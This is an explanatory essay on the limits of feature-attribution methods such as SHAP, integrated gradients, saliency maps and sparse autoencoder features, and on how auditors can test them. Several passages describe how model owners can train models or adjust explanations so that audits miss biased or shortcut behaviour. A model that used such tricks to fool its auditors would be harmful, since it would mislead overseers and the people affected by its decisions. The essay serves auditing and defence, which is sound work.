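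In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), Brown and Kvinge showed that small changes to the example images that define a concept can radically alter TCAV's result, with no change to the network. An auditor can avoid this by collecting the examples independently. It is harder to rule out that the network was trained to mislead TCAV. TCAV relies on a gradient inside the network, and the activations of real pictures probably also fill only a thin part of their space. If so, the argument of Anders and colleagues would apply to any part of the concept's direction that leads away from those activations.

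Counterfactual explanations can also be made to mislead, although they looked safer because the recipient can check them. Programs usually search for a counterfactual step by step from the applicant's own record, and the result can depend on the exact starting point. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and colleagues trained models for which this search suggested similarly demanding changes to both groups of applicants. After a slight, specific adjustment to the record, the same search found a much easier change. A bank that knew the adjustment could apply it only for the group it favoured, while an auditor running the ordinary search would see equal treatment.

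Every suggestion in this scheme can be true, in that following it would reverse the decision, and still mislead because the search misses easier options. An auditor could look for those options by starting the search from many slightly different versions of each record, which takes more queries but doesn't require access to the weights.

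## What can a feature attribution not tell you, even when nobody tampers with it?

In general, an auditor can't safely conclude from a score of 0 that the hospital tag doesn't matter on this scan, or from a high score that it does, even if nobody has tampered with the model or the input. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a class of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP.

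### Completeness and linearity

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Write $\phi_i(f)$ for the score that feature $i$ gets when the method explains model $f$ at input $x$, and $\mu$ for the baseline, which can be one input or a whole collection. A complete method divides up exactly the difference between this output and the average output on the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(f) = f(x) - E_{x' \sim \mu}\big[f(x')\big].$$

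A method is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores:

$$\phi_i(a f + b g) = a\,\phi_i(f) + b\,\phi_i(g).$$

Integrated gradients is complete because the slopes along a line add up to the total rise, and SHAP is complete because revealing the features one by one leads from the average output to $f(x)$. Both methods are also linear, because they use only gradients, integrals, averages and differences, and applying any of these to a sum of models gives the sum of the separate results.

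Both methods also give a score of 0 to a feature that the model ignores. For a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, these properties leave only one possible answer:

$$\phi_i(f) = f_i(x_i) - E_{x' \sim \mu}\big[f_i(x'_i)\big].$$

The score depends on the value of $f_i$ at the input and the average of $f_i$ over the baseline. The values of $f_i$ close to the input don't affect the score unless the baseline includes points there.

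### The case of a single feature

With one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, every complete method has to return $f(1) - f(0)$. Here are four models with their scores:

| Model | Score from any complete method | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| $\sin(2\pi x)$ | 0 | $2\pi \approx 6.3$ |
| $\min(10x, 5)$ | 5 | 0 |
| $5x$ | 5 | 5 |
| $15x - 10x^2$ | 5 | −5 |

Small changes in the feature strongly affect the first model's output, but the feature's score is 0. The second model's output rises by 5 before $x$ reaches 0.5 and is flat from there on, so small changes around the input have no effect, yet the feature's score is 5.

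The last three models make the same prediction and have the same score, but they would respond differently to a small increase in the feature. Suppose the feature is an applicant's income on some scale and the output is a credit score. If an applicant took the 5 as a reason to earn a little more, their credit score would stay the same under the second model, rise under the third, and fall under the fourth.

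### The theorem

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output changes when feature $i$ moves by at most some amount $\delta$. She has a test that looks at the attributions and answers yes or no, perhaps with some randomness. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a "yes" among all models that do react to such a change, and its specificity is the lowest probability of a "no" among all models that don't. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a complete and linear method and a rich enough class of models,

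$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1 .$$

Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "yes" with probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1 - p$, which add up to 1. No test based only on the attributions is guaranteed a higher sum.

The models $5x$ and $\min(10x, 5)$ in the table have the same score, so any test based on that score returns "yes" with the same probability $p$ for both. One of them reacts to small changes and the other doesn't, so the test's sensitivity can't exceed $p$ and its specificity can't exceed $1 - p$.

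The argument requires a class of models that contains such pairs. Neural networks easily meet this requirement, since $\min(10x, 5) = 5 - 10\max(0,\, 0.5 - x)$ needs only one rectified linear unit. At least part of the baseline must also lie outside the range being tested, so that changing the model there can change the score without changing the model near the input. If the baseline were a single point within $\delta$ of the input, differing only in feature $i$, a nonzero score would prove that the model reacts.

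Bilodeau and colleagues also apply their results to finding spurious features and to recourse (advising people how to get a better decision, as in the income example).

### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question first, and conclude that running the model many times can then outperform many more complicated attribution methods. To answer the auditor's question, the auditor would change feature $i$ by various amounts up to $\delta$ and compare the outputs, repeating this intervention test until satisfied.

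The number of queries an auditor needs depends on how rarely the output reacts. Suppose it changes noticeably in only 5% of the range she wants to cover. A random query then misses the change 95% of the time, and since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$, she needs 59 queries to find it with 95% probability. Testing every column of a 20-column loan application this way takes about 1,200 queries, which is trivial for most models. Testing every value in a 224 × 224 colour picture, which has 150,528 of them, takes about 8.9 million.

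If the output changes only when two features change together, the auditor has to test pairs of features. The loan application has 190 pairs and the picture has 11.3 billion, and she would have to try different amounts of change for each pair. In practice she would group pixels into patches, as LIME does, and accept that she could miss anything that doesn't fit them. SHAP also has to run the model many times to estimate its scores.

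### How far does the result reach?

The worst-case theorem shows that any given test fails on some models, but not that it fails on an ordinary trained network. When researchers planted hospital tags in X-rays, SHAP located them very well, so it can be much better than guessing on some real networks. But an auditor has no guarantee that hers is one of those networks.

An assumption about the model can supply part of a guarantee. In the one-feature case, suppose the slope changes by at most $K$ for each unit of $x$. The score is the average slope between 0 and 1, so

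$$\big|\, f'(1) - (f(1) - f(0)) \,\big| \le \frac{K}{2}.$$

With $K = 2$, a score of 5 means the slope at the input is between 4 and 6. For a linear model, $K$ is 0 and the score equals the slope. For $\sin(2\pi x)$, $K$ is about 39, and you can infer practically nothing about the slope from the score. The theorem doesn't apply to simple models because they can't behave one way near the input and another way further away.

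The theorem is also about local questions, which don't always make sense. A hospital tag is either on the scan or not, so there is no small change to consider. In a model with only that feature, the auditor wants to know the effect of removing the tag, which is exactly $f(1) - f(0)$.

With a second feature, that is no longer true of SHAP. Suppose that half of the scans carry a tag, half show a lesion, the two are independent, and the model gives these outputs:

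| | Tag | No tag |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| No lesion | 0 | 0.9 |

For a scan with both a lesion and a tag, removing the tag would lower the output from 0.9 to 0.6, but the tag's SHAP score is exactly 0. If SHAP reveals the tag first, the expected output falls from 0.6 to 0.45. If it reveals the lesion first, adding the tag raises the expected output from 0.75 to 0.9. SHAP averages these two changes, so they cancel. I chose the numbers to make them cancel exactly, which would rarely happen in a real model. But the score is still an average over scans with and without a lesion, while the auditor asked about this scan. She could have answered her question by running the model once on this scan with the tag removed.

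### Are explanations possible only for simple models?

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, take a different approach that includes gradients and counterfactuals. They ask how much a person learns about a model from one explanation. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that the person considers possible beforehand. Seeing the prediction at $x_0$ narrows it down to

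$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{\, g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0) \,\},$$

and seeing the explanation narrows it further, to the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ of models in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ that would also have received the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second set is less complex, and not just smaller, than the first. They measure complexity by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the best model in a set can match random labels.

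By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if all we know is that the model is differentiable. Learning that the slope at 1 is 5 rules out many functions, but the rest can still take almost any values elsewhere, so they fit random labels as well as the full set did. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP does if the trees are shallow. Günther and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that SHAP recovers the coefficients of linear and additive models.

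They blame the setup rather than the methods, since one explanation at one point can't determine a function that may be arbitrarily complicated elsewhere. They conclude that current explanations of this kind are meaningless to auditors and regulators unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable.

That claim goes further than the proofs. For any differentiable model, a gradient correctly describes how the output responds to very small changes at a given input. This is uninformative under the definition, which concerns the function as a whole. People usually want to know less than that, as the auditor with her tag does. The proofs also cover only a single explanation, whereas an auditor can collect many.

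The remedies that Günther and colleagues suggest are useful even to someone who finds the definition too strict. A developer could state how fast the model's output can change (the $K$ above), or guarantee that an explanation holds over a whole region around the input. We learn little from a slope of 0 at one point, but a slope of 0 everywhere within $\delta$ settles the question that no complete and linear method can reliably answer.

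### What defenders of Shapley values say

The usual defence of SHAP is that no other method meets the same reasonable requirements. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties that only the Shapley value has together: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, features that play the same part get the same score, features that contribute nothing get 0, and the scores for a sum of models are the sums of those models' scores. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) repeats the uniqueness result with slightly different requirements, but warns that recent work has found misleading scores under certain model structures.

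The first and last requirements on that list are completeness and linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues derive SHAP's failure from the same properties that make it unique, so its uniqueness does not answer their criticism.

Shapley values are also unique only once someone has chosen what to divide. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) notes that different baselines and reference data produce different Shapley values, and that other researchers have advocated rules that are linear, efficient (that is, complete) and symmetric but don't produce Shapley values. It proposes explaining a specific change, from an applicant's actual record to an altered one that would get a different decision. The method divides the space between the two records into a grid and treats each small step as a player in the game. The user at least knows which comparison the scores refer to, but the scores still divide one total and don't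 describe what would happen for records very close to either one.

A more practical argument for completeness comes from *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, which predicts complications during operations from measurements taken over time. Each signal supplies many features, so the researchers add up those features' scores to get one total per signal. Because the scores are complete, the totals stay on roughly the same scale as the predicted risk, whereas averages would not.

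That is a sensible use, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. A doctor who asks why this patient's predicted risk is above average wants the difference divided among the features, and a complete method does that. It is a mistake, though, to read blood pressure's share as a forecast of what would happen if the patient's blood pressure changed slightly.

### High scores for features that predict nothing

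A high score also doesn't show that a feature predicts the label. Suppose that the brightness of the lung on an X-ray is the sum of a disease signal and the exposure of the film, while the brightness of an empty corner depends on the exposure alone:

$$x_1 = \text{disease} + \text{exposure}, \qquad x_2 = \text{exposure}.$$

If exposure is unrelated to disease, the corner alone is useless for diagnosis. But the model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the disease signal perfectly, and it could not do so without the corner. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because it removes noise from another feature.

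For a patient with a disease signal of 1 and an exposure of 3, integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the lung a score of 4 and the corner a score of −3. The corner keeps the model accurate when the exposure varies, but someone looking for shortcuts would probably be alarmed by it, since it resembles the source tag on the horse pictures.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that many popular methods, including gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and counterfactuals, give nonzero scores to suppressors. The paper counts this against the methods, but whether it is a fault depends on the question being asked. The model uses the corner, so a score of 0 would be unfaithful. The score misleads only someone who takes it to mean that the corner carries information about disease.

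An intervention test on the corner wouldn't show whether the model uses exposure as a sign of disease, because brightening the corner alone does change the output. The auditor has to know how exposure affects the whole film to choose the right test, which is to brighten the lung and the corner together. That leaves the output unchanged, so the model isn't using exposure as a sign of disease.

### Correlated features and unstable rankings

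When two features nearly always occur together, training has little reason to prefer one over the other. Take two versions of the pneumonia model:

$$f = 0.2 \times \text{lesion} + 0.8 \times \text{tag}, \qquad g = 0.8 \times \text{lesion} + 0.2 \times \text{tag}.$$

The models $f$ and $g$ give the same output on every scan that has both the tag and the lesion, or neither. If there are few other scans, the two models are about equally accurate, and chance may decide which one training produces. SHAP with independent features ranks the tag first for $f$ and the lesion first for $g$. A dishonest owner can deliberately choose between such models, but an honest owner can also end up with either one.

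*Signal or noise?* measured something similar in neural networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained on the same data for the same task, but with different random seeds, all did well, yet the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was only 0.57 for recognising the heart's normal rhythm, a simple task for which few parts of the signal should matter. The paper appeals to the principle that models which compute the same function should get the same attributions, but two accurate networks don't necessarily compute the same function. They may rely on different parts of the heartbeat, and faithful maps would have to differ if they did.

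DrakeCaraker, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from 2026, claims that this instability is mathematically unavoidable. According to its main theorem, no ranking of features can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, which here means that it puts one feature above another whenever the chosen attribution method gives it a higher score in the model.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when the model is retrained.
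- It is complete, meaning that it decides every pair and allows no ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up.

The theorem assumes that for two interchangeable features, there are models that rank them in opposite orders, like $f$ and $g$ above. The proof is that a ranking that decides every pair must put either the tag or the lesion first, so if it stays the same for both models, it contradicts one of them.

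The preprint's proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the main theorem's only assumption is the one about opposite rankings. The reasoning is therefore almost certainly valid. But the assumption is close to the conclusion, and Lean can't check how often the assumption holds for real models. "Faithful" is also defined relative to the attribution method's scores, so a ranking can be faithful in this sense and still be wrong about what the model depends on.

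DrakeCaraker reports that 50 retrained models for a breast cancer data set produced 24 different rankings of the top three features. Among equivalent models for German Credit, the most important feature changed for 45% of applicants. Of 77 public data sets, 68% showed some instability.

The more precise predictions need caution. For models built from a long series of small decision trees, the theory predicts that the favoured feature outscores its twin by a factor of $1/(1 - \rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. This factor is about 5.3 at $\rho = 0.9$, but in the experiments at that correlation, the favoured feature appeared only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often in the trees. The preprint's figures also conflict on when the problem disappears. For two features with the same correlation whose true effects differ by 0.2, one table shows the ranking flipping 48% of the time and another shows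 it never flipping. The project's repository describes the paper as a submission to NeurIPS 2026, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

As a remedy, DrakeCaraker proposes training many models and averaging the size of each feature's SHAP scores across them, so that interchangeable features end up tied. This is a reasonable way to find out which features the data make useful, and a researcher looking for risk factors should probably prefer it to one model's ranking.

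Averaging attributions across models is the wrong method for judging a particular model. Suppose the hospital has bought $f$, which puts four fifths of its weight on the tag. Averaging the attributions of $f$ and $g$ gives the tag and the lesion 0.5 each, which describes neither model and makes $f$ look better than it is.

For the same reason, the preprint overstates its case when it calls SHAP-based audits for hidden discrimination coin flips. In its scenario, two audits reach opposite conclusions because they examine models trained from different seeds. One model may rely on postcode, as a stand-in for race, and the other on income, in which case both audits could be right. But an auditor can't assume that a finding about one version holds for the next. A bank that retrains its model every month would need a new audit each time, even if the data and training program stayed the same.

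## Which checks would justify trusting an explanation?

Someone with a heat map can test it by replacing the model's weights with random numbers to see whether the map changes, deleting the highlighted pixels, running a second explanation method, or editing a suspected feature and measuring how the prediction changes. Passing each check means something different, and a dishonest model owner can prepare for some of them.

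### Randomising the model

A heat map that stays the same after the model has lost everything it learned can't be explaining what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute the heat map of a picture for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
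3. Continue downwards, layer by layer, until no trained weights remain, and compare each new map with the original.

A second version of the test used a network trained on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of those labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed under randomisation. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed on any network or data set, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation maps by the Grad-CAM maps.

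Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results when the network's weights were randomized. The outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomized, although the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. The outline survives because these methods multiply by the pixel values. Suppose a picture of a digit has 784 pixels, and 634 of them are black, with the value 0. Gradient × input gives those 634 pixels a score of 0 whatever the weights are, so the maps of any two networks agree on at least those pixels, and both show the digit. The result for integrated gradients therefore depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite later work in which it passed once the signs were kept.

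A method can also fail a sanity check because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a picture of a digit contains nothing else to highlight, so similar maps from a trained and an untrained network are weak evidence that the method ignores the model. They built tasks where the right map was known. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other object. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one, so it passed the check on this task. The evidence is mainly example maps, but it shows that the method doesn't always ignore the model.

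Passing the test is easy for a method that produces noise. Randomisation tests often use the similarity index SSIM, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about 0. With variances of 0.01 and $C = 0.0009$, a common choice for values between 0 and 1, the factor is $0.0009 / 0.0209 \approx 0.04$. Noise therefore looks like a method that is extremely sensitive to the model. As Binder and colleagues point out, gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.

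They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the network's weights are randomised. Write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers and $g$ the upper ones. If $\phi$ doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does the output, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel a score of 0 both before and after randomising $g$.

In their own tests, which covered patches of the picture with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. It can do well here and still fail under randomisation, because a map that outlines objects will often highlight pixels that matter. Its false alarms in the tests by Sun and colleagues are more worrying for someone looking for shortcuts.

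### Readable features from random networks

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by how easily people or programs can interpret their features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this criterion by training autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. One language model described each feature, and an interpretability score measured how well a model could use the description to recognise where the feature was active.

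In many settings, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones, particularly for the larger models. A random network still preserves information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday". That feature is readable and may be faithful, but an auditor can't use it to find out what the model learned. Trained and random networks did differ in the range of words their features responded to. In later layers, features of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, while those of random networks still responded to only one or a few.

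Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. Their restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. One of the three restrictions was rather loose, though, because it let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting direction fell to 0.8. A direction that has moved that far can have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start, so it can learn a good deal.

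Their experiment with artificial data is more convincing. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variance. An auditor who reads an autoencoder's features may therefore never see the one that matters. SHIFT's results with the profession classifier are better evidence than readability, because Marks and colleagues measured how the classifier changed after they switched features off.

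### Deleting what the explanation highlights

If a heat map is right, deleting the pixels it ranks highest should lower the model's output faster than deleting random ones. This check takes little compute, but a photograph full of grey holes is unlike the images the model was trained on, so the output may fall because of the holes.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this problem. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. More than four fifths of the lost accuracy therefore came from the pictures' unfamiliar look rather than from missing information.

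Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), includes this correction. It computes a heat map for every training and test picture, deletes the highest-scoring 10 to 90% of pixels, and trains five new networks from scratch at each deletion level. If an explanation is good, deleting the pixels it scores highest should lower the new networks' accuracy more than deleting random pixels does. Testing 18 versions of the explanation methods on three data sets at five deletion levels required 1,350 networks.

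The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random deletion. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the input, did worse than a single map. Only two of its variants clearly beat random deletion, one that averages the squared scores and one that uses their variance.

The same paper tests retraining on a small synthetic dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative. The researchers used the worst possible ranking, deleting the 12 useless features first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone.

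But retraining replaces the audited model with a different one. Suppose the tag and the lesion always occur together and the pneumonia model uses only the tag. A faithful map highlights the tag, ROAR deletes it, and the new network learns to use the lesion instead. Accuracy stays the same, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy, but they expect the drop to appear once all of those features are gone. That helps to evaluate a method over a whole data set, but it doesn't correct the score of this particular map. The new network can also use the deletion itself as a clue if grey pixels fill the corner only on scans that had a tag there.

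ROAR also favours blurry maps, a bias that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes as persistent. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing one method's maps made its result similar to those of the two methods that had been slightly ahead of it, even though smoothing adds no information about the model. Smoothing probably helps because a network can predict a single missing pixel from its neighbours but cannot easily fill in a solid block.

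To judge one particular model, it makes more sense to delete without retraining, choose replacements that look natural, and compare the result with random deletions of the same size and shape. A stricter version checks whether the scores predict the size of the change. One such measure, infidelity, is the average over many edits $I$ of

$$\big( I \cdot \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I)) \big)^2 ,$$

where $\phi$ is the list of scores, here read as the effect per unit of each feature. Take the pneumonia model $f = 0.2 \times \text{lesion} + 0.8 \times \text{tag}$ and a scan with both. Removing the tag lowers the output by 0.8. Scores of (0.2, 0.8) predict this exactly, while scores of (0.8, 0.2) predict 0.2 and get an error of 0.36. On a scan without a tag, however, there is only a lesion to remove, and the misleading scores (0.2, 0) get a perfect result. No removal check can test the importance of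 something that isn't in the input.

Sarpong and Commey add that the measures conflict. They cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another.

### Asking for a second opinion

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared less about the exact scores than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign.

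The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}.$$

The agreement between two feature rankings needs to be compared with chance. Two random rankings of $d$ features share, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of their top $k$ features, which is 25% for the top 5 of 20 but 71% for the top 5 of 7.

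Tests with six explanation methods on four data sets confirmed that disagreement is common. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. One interviewee described two explanations of a refused loan. In the first, a bankruptcy counted towards refusal, and in the second it counted against refusal. The interviewee said they could trust the prediction only with the first explanation. Someone who chooses that explanation because it is more plausible still doesn't know which one is faithful.

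Disagreement between two explanation methods doesn't prove that either is broken, because they may measure different things. Before treating a disagreement as a real conflict, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they replace missing values, and then estimating the sampling error.

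Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence because the methods can share a blind spot. On the pneumonia scan without a tag, gradient × input, LIME and integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 all assign the tag no importance, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. A developer can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control during training to spare users confusion, but a model trained this way will pass an agreement check by design.

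### Editing the suspected feature

An intervention test, such as adding the tag to scans that lack it, requires no explanation method. The auditor needs query access to the model, an edit that changes the suspected feature and little else, and a control edit, such as the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues used.

If the tag changes the predictions and the control doesn't, the model relies on the tag for those scans, even if every heat map points to the lung. A negative result is weaker, but the auditor can quantify it. If she adds the tag to 299 randomly chosen scans and no prediction changes, she can be 95% confident that it would change the prediction for fewer than 1% of such scans, since $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$. This result covers only that tag in that position, and a model that reacts to a tag only beside a pacemaker could easily pass the test.

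Testing edits can't give the auditor a list of everything the model relies on, because she has to specify each edit. She can cover every patch of a picture in turn, but that only tests what is already there. She can't test every possible addition, because even a black-and-white pattern of 10 × 10 pixels can take $2^{100}$ forms, or about $10^{30}$, before colour or position is varied. Trigger reconstruction avoids trying every pattern by following the gradient, but it misses patterns that the gradient doesn't lead to.

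Explanations are useful here for finding possible shortcuts to test. Even an unreliable heat map can point to a corner of the image worth testing, and if the model doesn't rely on that corner, the test will usually show it. But if the map fails to highlight a shortcut the model does use, nobody thinks to test for it.

An auditor with the training data can estimate how often that happens by running a planted-shortcut experiment on a copy of the data. Sarpong and Commey recommend the text version by Bastings and colleagues, and warn that the planted shortcut has to resemble the kind the auditor is looking for. An explanation method's success in revealing a hospital tag is little evidence that it would also reveal a shift in brightness.

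### When the owner has a reason to mislead

The randomisation test does not protect against a dishonest model owner, because it evaluates the explanation method and not the model. Heo and colleagues trained networks to produce false heat maps. Those maps depend on the trained weights, so randomising the weights would destroy the maps, and the method would pass even though the model had been manipulated.

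Deletion tests are more useful. One of them exposed one of those manipulated networks, because deleting the highlighted pixels affected the output less than deleting random ones. Intervention tests also work as long as the model can't distinguish the edited inputs from real ones. Both tests require the auditor to run the model on inputs she chooses.

Access to the weights lets an auditor use gradients and search for triggers, and access to the data lets her draw her own samples and baselines. If she chooses the explanation method after the company has fixed the model, the company has to prepare for every method she might use. For example, if the company has managed to fool three of eight methods and she picks two at random, the probability that both are fooled is $\tfrac{3}{8} \times \tfrac{2}{7} \approx 0.11$. Related methods tend to fail together, so she should choose from different families.

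Many companies won't share their models' weights, but cryptography can partly substitute for access to them. ExpProof, a system published in 2025, uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment that ties it to one model. With each decision, it then supplies an explanation and a proof that the explanation came from that model by the agreed procedure. An applicant can check the proof without seeing the weights.

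This stops the company from inventing an explanation or computing it on a less biased model, but it doesn't make the explanation faithful, because the proof covers only the calculation. The combined model that Slack and colleagues built, which gives biased outputs for real people and harmless ones for artificial records, is a single fixed program. A company could commit to it, run LIME on it honestly, and issue a valid proof for an explanation that hides the role of race.

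The film-review study by Schneider and colleagues showed that human judgement is a poor final check on explanations. Experience may not help much, since Krishna and colleagues cite research by Kaur and others in which data scientists poorly understood the explanation tools and could not use them effectively to debug models. Adebayo and colleagues saw a similar danger in edge detectors, because a person who sees the outline of a bird on a picture labelled "bird" easily takes it for the model's reason.

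### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes that are explained afterward. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a points system, is its own explanation. She argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially when the data is a table with meaningful columns.

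This is right for the two-feature pneumonia model, because anyone who reads $0.2 \times \text{lesion} + 0.8 \times \text{tag}$ can see the shortcut without running SHAP or waiting for a scan with a tag. The formula would also have revealed a trigger that never appears in the data.

One reply is that complex models such as deep networks are often more accurate than simple ones, which Krishna and colleagues give as the reason people want to explain them. To use a simple model on X-rays, someone would first have to turn pixels into a column called "lesion", and the network that does this may be as hard to understand as the original. Baniecki and Biecek note that explanations have been useful in fields such as drug discovery despite this criticism. However, a chemist can test a suggested molecule in the laboratory, while someone refused a loan usually can't test anything.

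Readable models can also mislead. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes. The bank's tax column is another warning. Written out, that score is

$$0.9 \times \text{gender} + 400.1 \times \text{income} - 1000 \times \text{taxes},$$

which is as simple as a formula can be, and a hurried reader would still think gender hardly matters. A rule based on postcode is just as readable, but reading it won't tell anyone whether postcode stands in for race.

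These replies don't favour explaining black boxes, since post hoc explanations have the same problems and may also be unfaithful to the model. When a readable model is about as accurate, Rudin's position is hard to argue against, but it is less useful to an auditor who has to judge a network already in use.

### A checklist for reporting attributions

Many explanations reach readers with no information about how someone produced them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose ten items that a study should report, and describe the list as a proposal, with no official standing:

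| What to state | Items |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the exact output explained; what counts as a feature and how the display alters the scores; the baseline |
| The method | How it replaces missing features; the path or sampling scheme; which formal properties it satisfies; sample sizes, random seeds and approximation error |
| The evidence | A randomisation test; one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; known failures that could apply |

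The items on the baseline and the missing features would resolve many apparent conflicts between methods. The paper's two worked examples take only a few lines each, so little work is needed.

The list works best when researchers aren't trying to mislead, because none of its ten items covers how they chose the inputs they show. The vendor who explains the X-ray model with gradient × input, and only on scans without a tag, could fill in every item truthfully. A buyer should therefore also ask for explanations of randomly drawn scans, and for the result of adding a tag to those scans.
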